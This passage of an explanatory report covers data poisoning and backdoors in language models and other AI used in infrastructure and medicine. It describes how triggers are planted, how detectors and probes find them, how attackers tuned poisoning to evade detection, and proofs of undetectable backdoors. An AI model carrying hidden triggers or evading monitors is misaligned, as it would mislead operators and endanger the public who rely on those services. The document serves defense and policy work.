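An attacker can also make a medical language model harmful by adding ordinary false statements to its training data, without using a trigger. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues put false medical information into a popular dataset for training language models. Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm, according to a summary by the New York medical centre NYU Langone. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a notice from the US government's patient safety service, says the resulting models could compromise patient safety.

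In the 260-billion-token training set from the 250-document experiment, 0.001% would be 2.6 million tokens, or about 1,500 documents of the length used there. A persistent publisher could produce that many (the Pravda network has 40,000 archived articles), but the pages would still have to pass the developer's filters. Fine-tuning on clean data might also weaken the effect, as it did in Graf and colleagues' tests.

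HealthManagement.org's *Data poisoning a threat to medical LLMs* concludes from the study that developers need more than conventional benchmarks to validate medical models. It recommends checking a model's answers against biomedical knowledge graphs, which are databases of established medical facts and the relations between them.

Someone with access to a finished model can insert false facts without poisoning any data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers did this by changing 1.1% of a model's weights. They tested the method on 1,025 incorrect biomedical facts, and the model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks. A hospital that downloaded such a model could therefore run its usual tests and see nothing wrong. Harm to patients would depend on how often clinicians asked about the altered facts and whether they checked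 the answers, which neither experiment measured.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

In some of the best-documented cases, attackers only placed material where a developer might collect it, while in others they changed a model's behaviour or did damage by other means.

| Case | What the attackers did | Did it change a model's behaviour? | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Fed abuse to a chatbot that learned from users | Yes | Microsoft withdrew the chatbot |
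| VirusTotal | Submitted near-copies of one ransomware family | Yes | The service misclassified the family |
| Gmail's spam filter | Sent millions of emails to mislead it | Not established | None established |
| Pravda network | Published articles that reached a public web archive | Not established | None established |
| PyTorch package, 2022 | Uploaded malware under the name of a real component | No | Theft of data from users' machines |
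| Hugging Face, 2024 and 2025 | Hid malware in model files | No | Not established |

The last two cases come from *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a study from Sandia National Laboratories in the US. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a package called "torchtriton" to Python's public software index. It had the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used tool for building AI models, and the standard installer installed the false version instead of the real one. The package then sent usernames, system settings and files from the user's home directory to the attackers.

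In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face that exploited the weakness of the "pickle" format described earlier. Researchers were still finding such models a year later. These are real attacks on the AI supply chain, but they are conventional malware. They show that attackers already use model repositories to get into other people's computers, and that some users open files without checking them.

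None of these cases interrupted power, water, transport or health care, but conventional cyberattacks have interrupted essential services. An attack on Ukraine's grid in December 2015 cut off electricity, and ransomware led the Colonial Pipeline company to shut down a major US fuel pipeline in 2021. Manzoor and colleagues report that the energy sector accounted for 10.7% of all cyber incidents in 2022.

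The lack of a confirmed outage from poisoning is some evidence that such attacks are rare or unrewarding, but it would be stronger evidence if the attacks were easier to recognise. Investigators of a break-in can often find stolen passwords, malicious files or unusual connections. To trace a bad forecast to poisoning, they would have to suspect the model, still have its training data, and distinguish deliberate errors from accidental ones. An operator who retrained the model without investigating might destroy the evidence.

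### Why an attacker might prefer to break in

Smith and Ingram say that attacking the computers around a model is often more practical than the mathematical attacks in the research literature, if the attacker has access to those computers. Someone inside the utility's network could delete an alarm before the sorter received it, or replace the sorter with a program that marks everything as not urgent, without having to work out how a few hundred training examples might shift the weights. The attacker could also slow the model down, or flood staff with false alarms until they stopped trusting the model.

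An attacker with no access to the network can still distort demand forecasts, because these depend on the weather and forecasting programs often collect temperatures from an online service. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, showed that false temperatures alone could push a forecast up or down, and that the attacker needed no knowledge of the model or the grid. Agah and colleagues, whose review includes this study, note that an error of even one degree can cause a large mistake in the forecast.

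*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) applies the idea to the hours after a blackout, when operators reconnect customers in stages based on forecasts of their power use. A false forecast could lead to a plan that the network can't support. Many utilities now run forecasting models on cloud platforms, so an attacker may be able to learn how a model behaves by sending it queries. These attacks change live inputs, not training data, so they take effect immediately and end when the false data stops.

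Existing safeguards would also contain many of the errors. A float switch closes a valve when the water gets too high, whatever the detector reports. Operators can keep spare generation ready and switch to manual control. They can also restrict the AI's permissions and connections, require a person to approve important actions, and keep a way to undo them, an approach that Thapa and colleagues call bounded deployment. The simulated network that could limit car charging shows how much one such control can matter.

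These safeguards have gaps. An interlock prevents a specific dangerous state, but a plan can be bad without producing one. In the backdoored forecasting tests, fewer than 1% of voltages went out of range on average, but the plans became much more wasteful. The water plant's detector is itself a safeguard, and an attacker who disables it removes the early warning but still has to get past the float switch. Thapa and colleagues also note that researchers usually test defences offline, on models they can examine. Operators must keep services running continuously, often with a vendor's closed model, old equipment and little time for testing.

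### What poisoning offers instead

The sceptical argument is strongest when the attacker already has access to the operator's systems, but poisoning is more useful to an attacker without that access. Even if a control room has no internet connection, its staff still install models and updates from outside, and these could carry a flaw planted in public training data. The attacker may not need to know which operators use the model.

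An attacker who gets a backdoor into an isolated network still needs something to trigger it. If the trigger is a rare string, someone would have to get that string into the network too. An ordinary trigger, like the one Hu and colleagues tested, doesn't have to be brought in, but the attacker loses control over when the backdoor activates. It might activate during testing, or on a quiet day when engineers have plenty of time to deal with it.

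Poisoning also lets an attacker finish work months or years before anything goes wrong. By then, the attacker may have deleted their accounts and the operator may have deleted its logs. But a long delay also gives the operator time to fine-tune the model, replace it or change how it is used, which could make the poison ineffective. Similarly, Kravchik and colleagues consider very long poisoning campaigns usually impractical because normal changes in the plant would make the poison ineffective.

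The attacker may also be able to deny that an attack took place. A forecast that overestimates solar power on one evening when electricity is expensive looks like an ordinary mistake. An investigator would need the training data and a record of who supplied it to prove that the error was deliberate, and few operators could obtain either for a base model.

Deniability is of little use to a ransomware gang, which has to announce itself to get paid, but is much more useful to a government that wants to disrupt a rival's services without openly attacking them. However, the government might never be able to test a planted weakness on the real target, and the operator could remove the weakness by accident when it next changed models.

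## Can poisoned data and backdoored models be found and repaired?

Some poisoned data and backdoored models can be found and repaired, and the chances are better the earlier a defender acts. Developers can check data before they train on it, train in a way that limits the effect of a few bad examples, and search a finished model for backdoors. Researchers have had good results at each stage, though mostly on small models and with poison they made themselves. An operator that downloads a finished model can use the first two defenses only in its own fine-tuning.

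### Checking data before training

The hash checks described earlier detect changes made to data after the hash was recorded, so they can't detect data that was already harmful. If a contractor mislabels a batch of alarm records, then calculates the hash and delivers both to the utility, the hash will match.

Provenance records have a similar limit, since an accurate record can name a dishonest supplier. They are most useful after something has gone wrong. A utility that finds one bad alarm record can then pull out everything else from the same source and work out which of its models trained on that data.

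A defender can judge the content itself by looking for outliers. A program turns each record into a list of numbers, measures how far the record lies from others with the same label, and discards the most distant ones. This can catch crude label flipping, because an overheating transformer filed under "not urgent" looks unlike the routine messages around it. It is much weaker against clean-label poison, which the attacker designs to look normal. The anomaly detectors that Chen and colleagues ran on their poisoned grid data did no better than guessing. Strict filtering can also remove a utility's records of alarms that came before real failures, because these are rare and unusual too, and they are the records the model most needs to learn from.

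Developers can also have a language model screen the data for harmful content. However, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misbehave.

Even when a filter finds the examples that show a bad behaviour, removing them may not remove the behaviour. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits, such as confusion about the date, in a version of Google's Gemini. For some traits, they found that dropping a small set of prompts from the fine-tuning data changed nothing, but having a different teacher model answer those prompts removed the trait. These traits seem to have come from the model that wrote the original answers, through examples that looked fine individually. Nobody had planted them, but a planted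 trait might spread the same way, which is another reason to record which model wrote any synthetic training data.

### Training many models and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) assumes that some poisoned data will get through and limits what it can do. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of several groups, based only on the example's content. A separate model trains on each group, and the models vote on every answer. Each example an attacker adds can affect only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

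Suppose the utility splits its archive among 251 models, and 181 of them call a new alarm urgent while 70 call it not urgent. Each poisoned record can at worst move one vote from the first side to the second, which narrows the gap of 111 by two. After 55 such records the vote is 126 to 125 and the answer still stands. A 56th could reverse it. In general, if the winning answer has $a$ votes and the runner-up has $b$, no set of $m$ added records can overturn the answer as long as

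$$m < \frac{a-b}{2}$$

Deleting a record counts the same as adding one. Changing a record may count twice, because the new content can move it to a different group, affecting both groups. The guarantee in this example therefore covers 27 changed records, unless the utility assigns records to groups by something the attacker can't alter.

Because this guarantee is a proof rather than a test result, it holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Each answer comes with its own guarantee, so the utility can see that a 181 to 70 vote would withstand 55 added records and a 130 to 121 vote only four. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, because it applies to any input, including one that contains a trigger. It doesn't cover misleading inputs that would have fooled clean models.

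How much poison the method can withstand depends heavily on the task. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they could do so against only nine. A guarantee against 500 added images requires a gap of more than 1,000 votes, and so more than 1,000 models, each trained on at most about 60 of the 60,000 training digits. A model can learn to recognise digits reasonably well from 60 examples, but it needs far more to recognise animals and vehicles in photographs.

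In one experiment, 250 documents were enough to put a simple backdoor in a language model. Withstanding that many added documents takes a gap of more than 500 votes, so a developer would need at least 501 models even if they always agreed. If the developer split the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model in that experiment, each of the 501 would get about 520 million. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that suits a model with 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion. Training 501 models as good as the original would take 501 full runs on separate data, or about 130 trillion tokens. In either case, all 501 models would have to run for every question, and their answers would have to be counted, which is easy for "urgent" and "not urgent" but not for a paragraph of advice.

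A much more efficient version of partition-and-vote is unlikely. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by using each part of the data in several models. But *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit for all defences. If the most efficient learner needs $n$ examples for a task, the number of poisoned examples that a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate is at most roughly proportional to $N/n$. If that is right, partition-and-vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence. The formula also implies that more clean data increases protection with this method, unlike in the ordinary training runs, where 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size.

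The method is more practical for fine-tuning, since a utility could probably train 251 small adaptations of one base model. But the guarantee would then cover only the utility's archive. A backdoor in the base model would be in all 251 copies and could determine the result of the vote. A contractor's batch of several thousand records would also far exceed the 55 records in the example. The utility could group records by supplier so that each supplier influenced only one vote, but few utilities have enough suppliers for this to work.

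### Searching a finished model for its trigger

An operator that receives a finished model has to examine the model itself. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced a programme on this problem, called TrojAI, in 2019. Research teams submitted detection programs, and the organisers tested them on clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, but it works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison, and gets much worse on large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that makes the model misbehave. It takes more computation but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

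Simple guessing won't find a language model's trigger, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion possible three-token triggers. The scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) narrows the search by using what the model has memorized. Given only the special tokens that normally mark out a conversation, a backdoored model tends to output pieces of the data that created the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects these outputs, picks out suspicious fragments, and scores each one by its effect on the model. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output nearly the same every time. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact string.

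According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (87.8%) with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In a harder test on six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most. Microsoft says varied outputs like these are more difficult for the scanner and recommends using it as one of several layers of defence.

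Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that flagged one clean model in five would have a 5.5% chance of flagging none of the 13. When backdoors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged models are clean. If one in 1,000 public models had a backdoor, and a scanner caught 88% of those but also flagged 1% of clean models, only about one in twelve flagged models would have a backdoor.

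*Patronus*, published in December 2025, presents a method for detecting backdoors in base models that customers later fine-tune. The method searches for a trigger word that pushes many different sentences towards the same internal representation. In one backdoored model, the representations of a sentence with and without the trigger had a similarity of 0.08, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Different sentences containing the trigger had a similarity of 0.99 to one another. In a clean model, the same two figures were 0.97 and 0.65. The search detected 435 of 436 backdoored models and flagged none of 15 clean ones.

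This near-perfect score comes from a favourable test. All the backdoors came from two families of attack that map the trigger to a fixed representation, which is what the search looks for. Most of the models were BERT and similar text models, much smaller than current language models. The researchers also tested a model with 1.3 billion parameters, but only on sorting text into categories.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, finds triggers without running the suspect model. The method compares the suspect's weights with those of the base model, calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary, and checks which token stands out compared with a few clean fine-tuned models. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The comparison requires a trusted base model, so it can expose a backdoor added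 during fine-tuning but not one already in the base model.

| Method | Backdoored models detected | Clean models wrongly flagged | Model size | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | 270 million to 14 billion parameters | Weights |
| *Patronus* | 435 of 436 | 0 of 15 | Mostly BERT and similar small models | Weights and some clean text |
| Khilar's weight comparison | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6, in a separate test | About 360 million parameters | Weights, a trusted base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions |

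All three methods need the model's weights. A utility that uses a model through a provider's online service doesn't have them, so it can only send inputs and study the answers. It would have to rely on the provider to run the scan and report the result honestly.

### What detectors miss

Attackers can learn how a published detection method works and try to evade it. Khilar tested this by adding the detection score to the poisoning process as a penalty, so that training would keep the score low. The detection method then missed the trigger in all eight models, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy stayed the same. *Patronus* did better against an attacker who tried to blur the pattern it detects, but its designers chose that attack themselves.

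A backdoor that works only some of the time can also be harder to find. In one TrojAI round, the four best detectors had perfect scores on models where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with weaker triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. In an earlier round, with models that answered questions about a text, most detectors did only slightly worse on weak backdoors. The pattern isn't a general rule, but it is a concern because an attacker who can try many times may not need a reliable trigger.

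A detector that flags a clean model may still have found a real weakness. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can learn shortcuts that behave like backdoors, for instance by associating cows with grass. An attacker who discovers such a shortcut can use it much like a planted trigger, so an operator may have reason to reject a flagged model even if nobody tampered with it.

The results so far also give little evidence about the largest models. TrojAI didn't evaluate AI agents or models with more than about seven billion parameters. In research that Khilar reviews, one method of detecting poisoned fine-tuning from a model's weights got a perfect score on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but only 0.65 (guessing would score 0.5) on one with 7 billion.

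### Watching a model's internal activity

A defender may be able to detect a backdoor as it activates, without knowing the trigger in advance. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers inside the model as it processes an input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes probes that scored above 99% at detecting when a backdoored model was about to misbehave (guessing would score 50%). Some of these probes were trained only on generic pairs of contrasting statements that did not contain the trigger. Reese and colleagues also found that probes can work well on language models, but that their performance depended significantly on how the backdoor was introduced.

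Recognising a trigger is easier than controlling what it does. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German at a trigger. The researchers broke the models' internal activity into separate features and used these to tell prompts with the trigger from ordinary ones almost perfectly. The features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the switch, but disabling some other features suppressed it.

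Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is putting more effort into this kind of monitoring. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so relying only on what they write is becoming riskier. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. An operator could use such a tool as an extra alarm if the operator runs the model itself or the provider offers the monitoring.

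### Repairing the model

Once a utility knows a trigger, it can quickly block inputs that contain it, but this defense is incomplete. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also activate the backdoors it tested, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. A filter that looks for one exact string could miss many other strings that activate the backdoor.

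Pruning is meant to remove the backdoor itself. In the classic version, the defender runs the model on clean data, finds the artificial neurons that stay mostly inactive, and deletes them in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. *Patronus* instead inserts the triggers it has found into correctly labeled training examples and trains the model on these, so that it learns to ignore the triggers. The table compares attack success rates on three tasks after the researchers fine-tuned a backdoored BERT model for each.

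| Treatment | Sentiment of film reviews | Offensive posts | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 98.45% |
| Pruning | 47.97% | 98.40% | 3.44% |
| Training on the discovered triggers | 7.67% | 29.86% | 2.06% |
| Model that never had a backdoor | 8.02% | 30.90% | 4.12% |

The values in the last row are above zero because even a clean model makes mistakes, and some happen to match what the attacker wanted. Pruning almost eliminated the backdoor in the spam filter but barely affected the one in the classifier for offensive posts. Training on the triggers brought all three down to about the level of a clean model, but it can't repair a backdoor if the search misses its trigger.

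Removing the part of a model where a detector found evidence of a backdoor may also fail to stop the attack. Khilar restored every weight that the detection method had examined to its value in the clean base model, and the attack still worked 97% of the time. The changes to those weights had made it possible to identify the trigger, but the attack didn't depend on them.

Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still an unsolved problem. They consider some methods promising but say defenders can't be certain that a treated model is clean. The most dependable repair is still to retrain without the poison. A utility can do this if the poison was in its own archive and it has kept the clean base model. If the base model itself is backdoored, ordinary fine-tuning on clean data may leave the backdoor in place, and the utility can't repeat the original training. It would have to wait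 for the developer to fix the model or start again from a different base model, and it may know no more about that model's history.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no practical detector can find certain backdoors, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Better detectors could still solve the failures seen so far.

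Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction works on any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a check to the model that reads small details of the input, such as the last digits of several numbers, as a message and its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original model. A tester who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ, and seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help the tester make new ones. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that this kind of backdoor can survive further training.

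That proof covers a customer of a hosted model, but not somebody who can open the model and look for the signature check. The second construction is hidden even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Telling the tampered model from an honestly trained one would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. In the 2022 paper, the proof covers only two simple kinds of model, one based on random features and one with a single hidden layer. Khilar reports later proofs for some image models and for a class of deeper networks, including a proof that holds even if the tester has unlimited computing power.

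Both constructions require an attacker who controls the training or the finished model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only plant text on websites can't get the same kind of secrecy if the secret rule for recognising triggers reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. The model has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn it too. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard to install. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With a simple rule, the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule became more successful together. With a cryptographically hard rule, neither did better than chance.

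This is of limited use to a utility because the defender needs the weights and many inputs already marked as triggered or not, which may exist only after an attack. The proof covers reconstructing the rule from those examples, not detecting a backdoor. It also excludes poisoned inputs that an attacker has optimised, as in some clean-label attacks.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two years after the proof that backdoors can be undetectable, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

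Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers correctly for 85% of inputs, chosen at random, and wrongly for the rest. To add $x$ and $y$ safely, pick a random number $u$ and use the program three times, to calculate

$$(x+u) + (y-u)$$

The random number cancels out, so the answer is still $x+y$, but the program never has to add $x$ and $y$ directly. The program gets all three steps right about 61% of the time. Repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The same method can work on a backdoored model. The attacker has made the model give a wrong answer on one particular input, but the defender runs it only on random inputs, where it is nearly always right, and combines the answers.

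The method needs no access to the weights, so in principle a customer of a hosted model could use it. But the correct answers must follow a pattern that lets the defender work out one answer by combining others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their results for tasks where the truth is close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function from a class that includes shallow decision trees. Electricity demand may depend on temperature simply enough to make the method worth testing on a forecasting model. But there is no obvious way to work out whether an alarm message is urgent by combining the model's answers for other, randomly chosen messages.

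## What are operators and suppliers told or required to do?

No practical test can yet show that a downloaded model has no backdoor, so an operator depends partly on what its suppliers did and will confirm in writing. Governments have published plenty of guidance on this, but nearly all of it is voluntary, and binding law covers much less. The EU's AI Act names data poisoning and model poisoning, but its requirements for infrastructure systems start only in December 2027. In the US, no federal law requires the developer of a base model to check its training data for poisoning, though many power companies must follow cybersecurity standards that cover part of the problem.

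### Voluntary advice on training data

The most detailed official advice on poisoning is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency issued in May 2025 with five other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It is for organisations that use AI systems, including infrastructure operators.

Much of the advice concerns record-keeping. The owner of a dataset signs the original version cryptographically, anyone who changes it later signs the change, and the history is kept in a ledger that people can add to but not rewrite. If the database fails a certificate check before a training run, the owner stops the run and audits the data. A utility could do this for its alarm archive, though signatures, like hashes, can't reveal records that were false from the start.

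When an organisation uses a model trained by someone else, the agencies want the developer to give assurances about its data sources and certify that the training data contained nothing known to be compromised. They also advise organisations not to use web-crawled data they can't vet. A utility can easily follow that advice when it fine-tunes a model, but nearly every language model it could download was trained on web-crawled data. The agencies concede that they can't prescribe precise filtering methods for foundation models, and call the work "a best-effort endeavor".

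Some of the advice fits poorly with experimental results. The NSA and its partners suggest adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples when there are few of them. Later experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Clarke and colleagues showed that extra clean data may not weaken a backdoor and can even strengthen it. The agencies also suggest that gradual changes in a model's behaviour are more likely to be natural drift, while abrupt changes are more likely to be an attack. The attack in the water plant experiment was gradual, so an operator using this rule would probably have blamed ageing equipment.

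### Voluntary advice on operational technology

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in total, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. It mentions data poisoning only briefly, but most of its measures would limit the harm from a bad model regardless of the cause.

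On data, the agencies advise operators to keep control of where their OT data is stored and who can change it. They prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system, so that the AI system has no permanent way in. On suppliers, they tell operators to demand:

- contracts that spell out a product's AI features
- a list of software components, and an account of where the AI models come from and where they run
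- a warning if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- limits on the vendor's use of operational data, including for training
- the option to run the product without a constant internet connection
- control over when AI features are on or off.

Testing should begin on equipment set aside for it, move on to realistic systems with real hardware attached, and only then reach the live plant. Once the AI is running, operators should log its inputs and outputs, keep an inventory of AI components and whatever depends on them, and train staff to check the AI's outputs against other sensors. The agencies also want operators to be able to bypass the AI and return to conventional automation or manual control, with set thresholds for doing so. Staff need to keep the skills to run the plant manually.

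CISA and its partners say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The utility's alarm sorter seems to comply, since an engineer decides what to do about each alarm. But if the engineers are always too busy to open the alarms marked "not urgent", the model is in effect deciding that nothing will be done about them.

The agencies also recommend continuously updating models with new OT data, although the attacker compromised the water plant's detector through retraining. They advise operators to validate models in simulation before deployment, but such tests would probably miss a backdoor.

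### NIST's unfinished profiles

NIST is working on two voluntary documents that could turn this advice into something closer to a checklist. The more advanced is the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft numbered IR 8596. It applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI.

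The draft drew more than 1,400 comments. It gave each recommended outcome a priority from 1 to 3, and many readers found the scheme unclear. In a discussion paper for an April meeting, NIST (2026) said it would prefer to drop the priorities, because a hospital, a shop and a power company may need to work on different outcomes first. That is reasonable for a document with such a wide audience, but a small utility with one security specialist would have to work out the order for itself.

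NIST planned to release a fuller public draft in 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December. The project page is now titled *Cyber SI Profile*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which NIST uses in recent publications instead of "AI".

The other document is a profile for critical infrastructure, which so far seems to exist only as a concept note from April 2026. NIST wants the profile to help operators state their requirements in terms that developers and suppliers can act on. The note's examples include plant-monitoring systems hardened against adversarial inputs, and diagnostic assistants that use AI bills of materials to make their recommendations traceable. The note sets no requirements and doesn't mention data poisoning by name. NIST is still asking operators how they use AI and where existing guidance is inadequate.

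NIST is also revising the classification of attacks described at the start. In November 2026, it published a draft of the next edition, which concentrates on AI agents and indexes attacks on them separately (NIST, 2026). It is accepting comments until 18 December.

### What signatures, component lists and contracts can prove

To sign a model, the publisher runs a program that computes a hash of every file, puts the hashes in a list, and signs the list with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's owner signed the list and that the files haven't changed. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025.

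A signature protects the utility against a copy that someone altered after publication, as long as the utility knows whose signature to expect. An attacker who uploads a poisoned model under a plausible name can also give it a valid signature. A signature also provides no information about the training data, so a developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages would still sign the backdoored model.

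A developer's signature also covers only the original weights. Fine-tuning changes them, so a utility that fine-tunes a model has to sign its own version and record which base model it started from. Compressing a model to run on smaller machines changes the weights too, so a customer who downloads a compressed copy can check the signature of the group that compressed it but not the original developer's.

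An AI bill of materials is a list of the models, datasets and software components in an AI system. CISA and its partners set the same minimum contents for this list as for other software, and refer to G7 work on possible additions. Two common formats for software lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets.

A supplier's list of components is most useful after somebody discovers a flaw. If a developer announces a backdoor in a particular base model, a utility with good lists can look up which of its products contain that model instead of asking every vendor. But the supplier writes the list and can omit a component, such as the larger model that wrote the training examples for a distilled one. Even an accurate entry may not help much, because "text from Common Crawl" would correctly describe a dataset with or without 250 poisoned pages in it.

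A contract can oblige a supplier to name the base model, describe the training data, report problems and pay for damage, but it can't guarantee that the supplier's statements are true. NSA and its partners advise customers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a model or dataset is free from known compromised data, although a developer who never looked for poisoned data could honestly sign one. The agencies also suggest that developers describe how they filtered their data and supply test results, which is better because the customer can then judge how thoroughly the developer checked.

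Financial compensation is also a weak remedy. A small vendor may be unable to pay for the damage caused by a blackout, and someone who downloads a free model usually gets only a licence that disclaims all warranties.

### Binding law in the EU

Article 15 of the AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data (data poisoning), attacks on pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning), and adversarial examples. The article therefore covers a poisoned base model inside a downstream system, but it does not specify which measures are appropriate.

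Infrastructure systems count as high-risk if they are safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties fall mainly on the provider, who develops the system or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. Providers assess the compliance of these systems themselves, and no outside body confirms it.

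These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. Systems already in service when the duties begin are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, which gives operators some incentive to install systems before then and avoid major changes afterwards.

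Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had a separate duty to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. In the official template for the summary, larger companies list the top 10% of the web domains they collected from, ranked by amount of content. An obscure site with a few hundred poisoned pages would probably not appear in that list. Developers of free, open models are exempt from much of the documentation but must still publish the summary.

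The strictest duties, which include adversarial testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity, apply to models whose capabilities could pose a systemic risk. The Act presumes this above $10^{25}$ training operations. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each training token, so a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

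operations, or 7% of the threshold. A utility that wants to run a sorter on its own machines would probably choose a model of about this size, whose developer wouldn't normally have these duties.

The EU's NIS2 directive already binds many infrastructure operators through national laws. It requires them to manage supply-chain security, including their relationships with direct suppliers. If a utility buys a finished AI tool for sorting alarms, the vendor is its direct supplier, but the developer of the base model may be two or three steps further up the supply chain.

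### Binding law in the US

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report their training and safety tests to the government. It also directed federal agencies to assess the risks of AI in each infrastructure sector every year. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The NIST documents produced under it are still available, but following them was always voluntary.

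The agencies had completed one round of assessments, covering all 16 sectors. In December 2024, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that no assessment fully addressed the six activities it considers the basis of a sound risk assessment. All the assessments identified uses of AI, but none measured risk by combining the likelihood of a harm with its severity, so none could fully match safeguards to risks. GAO recommended that the Department of Homeland Security quickly improve its instructions to the agencies, and the department agreed. The order that required the yearly assessments was revoked in January 2025.

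The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says that AI in safety-critical uses should be able to detect signs of data poisoning, but the plan doesn't bind private companies. It led to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which had more than 400 participants. The workshop's report lists the division of responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users as future work.

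Another executive order followed in 2026, and Orton (2026), in *AI Has Changed the Critical Infrastructure Threat Equation*, considers how it could reshape security standards and funding for essential services. Executive orders direct federal agencies, so this one would change a private utility's duties only if an agency used its legal powers to make a rule. CISA, which would do much of the practical work, is reducing its services to infrastructure operators, according to Alger in *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources*.

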